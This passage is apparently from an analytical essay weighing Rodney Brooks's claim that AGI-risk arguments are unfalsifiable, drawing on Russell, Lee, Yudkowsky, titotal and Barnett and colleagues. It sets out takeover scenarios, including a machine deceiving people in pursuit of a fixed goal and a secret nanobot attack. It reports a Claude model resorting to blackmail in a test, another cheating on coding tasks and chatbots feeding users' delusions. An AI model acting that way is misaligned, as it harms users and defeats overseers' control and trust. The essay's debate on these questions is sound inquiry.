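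Brooks defends his view in the comments by arguing that a machine would have to know what people want in order to trick them. This is convincing, but Russell's argument doesn't assume that the machine is ignorant. A con artist understands very well what the victim wants. Russell is partly responsible for the confusion, since his 2015 piece called the paper-clip machine's decisions "just plain dumb", which makes it sound as if the machine has failed to understand something. On his account, the machine lacks a reason to care, and the reader who argued with Brooks eventually made the same point.

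This doesn't show that anyone will build such a machine. Russell assumes a system that pursues a fixed objective, a design he calls the "standard model" of AI and wants researchers to replace. Brooks could accept everything Russell says about that design and still doubt that people would keep using it as it caused worse and worse trouble.

### Limits in the world

Brooks makes a better argument about limits near the end of his essay, when he explains why he thinks the paper-clip story is "a nutty fantasy". Most factories run on programmable logic controllers, a technology from 1968 that still imitates the electrical relays it replaced. To change how information flows through a factory, consultants spend weeks working out what is there, and then tradespeople rewire it. A major manufacturer of this equipment told Brooks it aimed for three software upgrades every twenty years. He expected people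 to be "in the loop worrying about physical wiring for decades to come".

This argument doesn't depend on knowing anything about AGI. Even if its properties are completely unknown, people know a good deal about the factories, laboratories and armies it would have to deal with, and they can look for limits there.

In *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world*, published in Understanding AI in late 2023, Timothy B. Lee says he thinks chess has misled people like Bostrom. A chess program has complete information about the board and the rules, so better algorithms and more computing power let it search further ahead. Lee thinks most tasks that matter aren't like this. Generals work with incomplete information and find out during the battle which of their assumptions were wrong. Thomas Edison tried 1,600 materials in search of a good light-bulb filament.

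Lee criticizes Bostrom's scenario in which an AI secretly builds a huge number of tiny robots that spread over the globe and attack everyone at once. He isn't sure that the robots are physically possible. If they are, he expects building them to take years of trial and error, expensive machinery, and help from people who would want to know what they were working on. When Lee raised this problem in an interview, Bostrom acknowledged it but suggested that a smarter designer could choose structures that tolerate uncertainty, like Lego bricks that click into place without any measuring. That would reduce the number of experiments, but someone would still have to test whether the structures fit together as planned.

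Lee also argued that knowledge is a bottleneck. A physics student who has reached the frontier after 20 textbooks won't become superhuman by reading another 180, and he suspected that AI would level off around human performance on many tasks for the same reason. This argument is less persuasive, because reading isn't the only way to learn. A program can search for new mathematical proofs and check them entirely on a computer. One of Lee's readers pointed out that the program AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, and that other programs had become very good at video games in which players can't see everything their opponents are doing. Lee's point about experiments is more persuasive, because a game is much quicker to repeat than a war or a drug trial.

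He thinks it is entirely possible that AI will eventually surpass humans at almost all cognitive tasks, and he doesn't claim that people have some special ability that machines can never match. But he doubts that a single system would do so quickly enough to take over, since rocket companies, chip companies and armies all have knowledge they are unlikely to share with it.

Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, gave a more general list of limits in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagined millions of copies of an AI that was smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, and asked what would still slow them down. Experiments on cells and animals take time. Sometimes the necessary data don't exist, and some systems are too complex or chaotic to predict far ahead. Laws and people's habits get in the way, and nobody can get around the laws of physics. He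 wrote that intelligence "isn't magic fairy dust", but he still thought that AI might fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into five to ten years, and he expected it to find ways around some of the obstacles over time.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organizational change than on its capabilities. They take seriously the possibility that AI could automate AI research, without assuming that superintelligence would follow.

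Slow organizations limit anything that people have to choose to adopt. If a hospital takes five years to approve a new system, the system can't help or harm its patients before then. This delay would protect people less against an AI that acted without waiting for permission, although the AI would still need someone to do physical work such as rewiring a factory.

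## Whether claims about future AI can be tested

Brooks writes that once a technology passes the magic line, "anything one says about it is no longer falsifiable". If he is right, no evidence could settle an argument about future AI that has passed that line.

A claim is falsifiable if some possible observation would contradict it. The philosopher Karl Popper made the idea famous by using it to distinguish science from other kinds of thinking. "All swans are white" is falsifiable, because a black swan would contradict it. It is also false, because Australia has black swans.

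"Somebody will build AGI by 2040" can't be tested now, but anyone alive in 2041 can check it. "Somebody will build AGI eventually" is untestable in a stronger sense, because it could always happen later and so no observation could ever contradict it. An untestable claim isn't necessarily false, though it can be both. A prediction made in 1980 that a computer would beat the world chess champion by 1990 would have been untestable at the time and also wrong, since Garry Kasparov didn't lose a match to Deep Blue until 1997.

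*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, is also a falsifiable claim. People could prove it false by building a superintelligence and surviving. The test would kill everyone if the claim is true, but that danger doesn't make the claim empty.

### What Brooks's step leaves out

Brooks goes from "we do not know its limitations" to "no longer falsifiable" in two sentences. But whether a claim is falsifiable depends on what it rules out, not on what the speaker knows. Someone with no idea how to build AGI can still claim that it will cure Alzheimer's disease within a year of being switched on. The claim would be reckless, but it would be easy to refute if a year passed without a cure. The speaker's ignorance is a good reason to distrust the claim, but it doesn't make the claim unfalsifiable.

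People also know of a few things that no future machine could do. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* argues that a superintelligence might find patterns in chaotic systems that humans have missed, but could not recover the information that chaos makes unpredictable. If no claim about far-off AI is falsifiable, then neither is Brooks's own claim that Russell's paper-clip program could never exist.

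Brooks is right, though, about believers who answer every obstacle by saying that a superintelligence would find a way around it, but won't say how or what would change their minds. No obstacle can count against their claim, just as no failed experiment can count against alchemy if the alchemist always blames the procedure.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky tackled a version of this problem in *Belief in Intelligence* (2008), nine years before Brooks's essay. He says he doesn't know what moves Kasparov would make in a chess game, and asks whether his belief that Kasparov is a highly intelligent player is "a cleverly masked form of total ignorance". He makes the problem harder by supposing that Kasparov's opponent is an ordinary grandmaster, Mr. G. Yudkowsky isn't good enough at chess to tell the two apart by their play. If he had to guess either player's next move, he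 would pick the one that looked best to him.

He answers that the belief is about how the game ends. He expects Kasparov to win, and a vast number of possible final positions would prove him wrong. The better he thinks Kasparov is, the more probability he puts on a win rather than a draw or a loss.

He also imagines a friend driving him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will arrive without being able to predict any of the turns. For that, he needs to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, can plan a route, and knows the city well enough.

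Yudkowsky's chess example is a good answer to anyone who thinks a forecast about a superintelligence must explain how it would win. But his forecast that Kasparov would beat Mr. G depends on knowing Kasparov's past results, directly or from someone else's report, and no superintelligence has a comparable record.

A forecast about one player can rest on the record of earlier ones. Someone who had watched chess programs improve year after year could have forecast that a program not yet built would beat Kasparov. That forecast would have had evidence behind it, though it would have been riskier than a forecast about Kasparov based on his own record, because improvement can stop. People now forecast AI in roughly this way.

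The rules of chess define each player's goal, whereas Yudkowsky and Soares think the preferences of a superintelligence would be practically impossible to predict. They can still argue that a much more capable machine would win a conflict with humanity, but Kasparov's strength at chess is not evidence that such a conflict would happen.

### Three frames of a falling apple

One of Yudkowsky's own claims sounds like what Brooks had in mind. It comes from *That Alien Message* (2008), a short story about a world where the average IQ is 140. Stars across the galaxy start to flicker, sending Earth one bit of information per second. After about a month and a half, people have around four million bits, which seem to form a picture. Another picture arrives every ten years, and after several of them people have worked out much of the physics of the senders' universe.

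Yudkowsky concludes that even Einstein made very poor use of his evidence. He writes that a superintelligence with a webcam, reasoning ideally about probabilities, would think of general relativity by the third frame of a falling apple. General relativity is Einstein's theory of gravity as the curvature of space and time. The machine might not consider it the most likely theory, but it would be "a hypothesis under direct consideration". It might even guess the theory from the first frame if it saw a bent blade of grass.

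Yudkowsky accepts that each new bit of evidence can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by their probability. He would like to add that no mind will ever come close to using its evidence that well, but he doesn't trust himself to set limits on a superintelligence. He says he would bet on it "if there were some way to judge the bet". This clearly illustrates Brooks's complaint that such claims can't be tested, and Yudkowsky noticed the problem himself.

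People still tried to check the claim. *Minds that make optimal use of small amounts of sensory data*, a LessWrong post, cited a program by the Cornell researchers Schmidt and Lipson as a proof of concept. The program took measurements of moving objects and found quantities that stayed constant, as energy does. A commenter, Silas Barta, objected that the researchers had done most of the thinking. They had reduced the scene to a few variables, chosen heavy objects so that air resistance hardly mattered, and told the program what kind of law to look for. Another commenter, evidently Yudkowsky, called the work "5% intelligence and 95% rigged demo" and agreed that it did not support what he had said.

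A computational physicist who blogs as titotal published the fullest check in 2023. *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?* assumes that the machine can decode the images and has unlimited intelligence, then examines what information the images contain. Two frames of a slightly rotating apple might reveal that there are solid objects in three dimensions. A third could suggest acceleration, but further frames add less and less information.

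In Newton's theory, all masses attract each other, so titotal calculates the attraction between two apples. For 100-gram apples half a meter apart, the force is about two trillionths of a newton. A gentle breeze pushes on an apple with about 0.02 newtons, billions of times more. The post omits dividing by the apple's mass when it converts the force into an acceleration, so its acceleration is about ten times too small. Even with the correct value, each apple would move only about a millionth of a millimeter in ten seconds, which no webcam could detect. Two apples falling side by side would even look like evidence against Newton's theory, because they both go down and don't seem to approach each other.

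The machine would also have simpler explanations. The ground might pull on everything with a constant force, or the camera might be on an accelerating spaceship. To prefer Newton's theory, the machine would have to suppose that something out of view had about 10<sup>25</sup> times the mass of the apple. Telling Einstein's theory from Newton's is harder still. Astronomers did it with precise measurements of Mercury's orbit and of starlight passing the sun, and footage of an apple would show neither.

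titotal reveals at the end of the post that its two pictures, one of an apple and one of grass, are computer-generated. The software that made them included neither theory of gravity.

One reader replied that Newton's and Einstein's theories predict practically the same thing for an apple, and that a mind familiar with the mathematics might find Einstein's at least as natural. titotal doubted the second point, because Einstein's equations take more to write out and are much harder to compute with. But the reader had found the weak point in titotal's argument, which tests whether the machine would give general relativity a "decently high likelihood". Yudkowsky says only that the machine would be considering it, and a machine that listed every short set of equations would be doing that before it saw an apple.

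titotal's calculation makes the strong reading of the claim very implausible using only facts about apples, air and cameras, without a superintelligence to experiment on. Brooks is therefore wrong that such arguments "can never be refuted". He does have a point about the weak reading, which survives mainly because it rules out so little.

### The charge in 2025

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make a similar criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, that its argument can't be tested. They run Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work, and begin by saying their critics think this will destroy the world. Like Brooks, they compare their opponents' reasoning to religion.

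They are more careful than Brooks about what they ask for. They say it would be unreasonable to demand a hostile superintelligence as evidence. But the book's theory is about what today's training methods produce, so it ought to predict something about today's systems. If it makes predictions only about superintelligence, they call it "functionally unfalsifiable".

Yudkowsky and Soares offer evidence in their online supplement, including a Claude model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that fed their users' delusions. They think such cases show that AI systems have "alien drives". Barnett and colleagues answer that blackmail, cheating and flattery are all very human. They add that the theory would most naturally predict AI plotting to kill everyone, but the millions of people who use AI every day rarely if ever catch it doing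 so.

This last point fits poorly with Barnett and colleagues' title, which calls the theory unfalsifiable. If the theory predicts plots and there are none, it is falsifiable and in trouble. They would presumably say that Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem by reinterpreting the lack of plots. Yudkowsky and Soares's book argues that friendly behavior is weak evidence about an AI's motives, because companies train chatbots to be friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that anyone could use this argument against a coworker who brings in homemade cookies. The cookies might be part of a plot to poison the office, but nobody should believe that without a specific reason.

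A defender of the book could answer that a test always compares two views. Suppose one person expects AI to stay friendly, and another expects it to seem friendly until it is strong enough to win. Both expect friendly chatbots for now, so seeing them can't refute either view, and it is unfair to call only the gloomy one unfalsifiable.

I think this is right about the evidence from friendly chatbots, but it doesn't make the two views equally likely. The poisoned cookies and the generous ones also look the same, but people don't consider them equally likely, because they know a lot about coworkers. The dispute is about what to compare AI with. Barnett and colleagues point to cars and planes, which people made safer by building them, watching them fail and fixing them. Yudkowsky and Soares think this method stops working once a failure can kill everyone. Neither comparison is conclusive, but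 people can argue about which is better.

Yudkowsky has also faced nearly the opposite complaint. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, draws on old papers and mailing lists and judges his track record to be worse than expected. That criticism presupposes that he has made claims that events can contradict.

### Brooks keeps score

Brooks dates his own predictions so that they can be checked. On January 1, 2018, he published a table of predictions about self-driving cars, robotics and AI, and human spaceflight, and he promised to review them every year until 2050. He predicted that most of the events would happen "no earlier than" a given year, and that others would happen "by" a given year or "not in my lifetime".

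In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks concludes that his predictions have held up fairly well but were a little too optimistic. He had expected a "next big thing" in AI, based on papers already published by 2018, to emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models fit this prediction well, although he admits he had no idea it would be them. He was too optimistic about conversational agents that remember long-term context and about robots that carry a parcel from a van to inside the front door.

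Brooks's worst miss from being too pessimistic is about taxis. He had predicted that no major US city would have a driverless service with free choice of pickup and drop-off points before 2032. By the start of 2025, he wrote that Waymo had one that "looks and feels like this" in San Francisco, eight years early. He puts the prediction in a category he calls "hemming and hawing" rather than counting it as a plain error, because remote workers help the cars when they get stuck.

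The human help does matter. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent requests for people to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. Too many requests came in at once, and stopped cars blocked intersections.

In July 2026, in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks loosened his definition of driverless to include services with remote helpers. He applied the looser definition to his prediction that driverless taxis would not reach fifty big US cities before 2028. He still expects to be right, because Waymo would have to expand from ten cities to fifty in a single year. If he applied the looser definition to San Francisco, his main remaining defense would be that Waymo doesn't always drop him at his house.

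Another weakness of "no earlier than" predictions as a test is that they fail only if something happens too soon, so a forecaster who is much too optimistic can still score perfectly. Brooks, for example, now thinks his dates for people on Mars, 2032 and 2036, were wildly optimistic, but he expects to mark them as "not wrong".

Brooks's post of August 1, 2026, *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, restates his view that new research ideas take 10 to 20 years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, while hype moves much faster. He writes that even software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, and that a technology needs over 50 years of large-scale use to reshape the economy. When a reader suggested that generative AI might be shortening these cycles, Brooks accused the reader of wanting to be among the chosen, alive "when Jesus returns". His reply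 addressed the reader's motives, although adoption figures could test the suggestion.

### Two statements from 2017

The 2017 essay also says that no program could understand a one-page computer program as well as a student one month into a first programming class, a claim that is easy to compare with the present. In 2026, AI systems often finish programming jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Brooks recalls that when he first tried ChatGPT, it invented functions that Apple's software didn't have. He says today's coding assistants don't cause that kind of trouble, and he credits them with "real progress" in a narrow field.

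Brooks could still deny that these programs understand anything, since "understand" is on his 2017 list of words that mislead people about machines. But then he would have to say what a student can do that the programs can't. If the test is to say what a page of code prints, or to find the bug in it, the programs pass.

The other statement is that Waymo had found no path to large-scale deployment after eight years of work. Brooks wrote in August 2026 that Waymo was licensed to run about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, though he called this tiny compared with the city's total number of cars. Waymo expanded to Austin and Atlanta in 2025 and promised five more cities for 2026, but in May 2026 it pulled back from freeway driving after several safety incidents.

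Both statements described 2017 and may well have been true then, but the forecasts Brooks attached to them can be tested in 2026. He wrote that real deployment of self-driving cars could take four to six decades from 1987, or until 2027 to 2047, and that forecast looks reasonable. He also argued from the state of programming in 2017 that AI was "a long way" from being better than humans at writing AI systems, and that forecast has held up much less well.

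### Which claims about danger this tests

Home robots are progressing more slowly than even Brooks expected. In July 2026 he wrote that nobody had demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home, including its steps, so his predicted dates of 2030 for an expensive product and 2035 for an affordable one were "in real danger". No robot had reliably done any of the jobs he had hoped robots would do for the elderly, such as helping someone out of bed.

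Some AI-risk writers have put dates on their expectations too. "AI 2027", which Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in 2025, describes a scenario in which AI takes over AI research during 2027. If people are still doing most of that research when 2028 begins, that will count against the scenario. A forecaster might instead give even odds that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks by some date. No single outcome could refute those odds, but a long series of such forecasts would show whether the forecaster's probabilities are reliable.

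These forecasts all concern what AI and robots can do and when people will use them. They are relevant to danger only because a machine would have to be very capable to take over the world. If the scenario is right about 2027, Brooks's 2017 remark that there was "no evidence at all" for superintelligence will look even worse than it does now, but that won't show whether such a machine would have harmful goals.

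Evidence about whether people can control future AI has to come from how AI systems behave. Barnett and colleagues expect a long middle period in which AI can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and people find the problems and fix them. If the fixes keep failing as the systems get stronger, that will count against this view. If the fixes keep working, Yudkowsky and Soares can still say that the real test comes only when an AI is strong enough to defeat humans. To be taken seriously, they would need to say in advance what they expect to see before that point.
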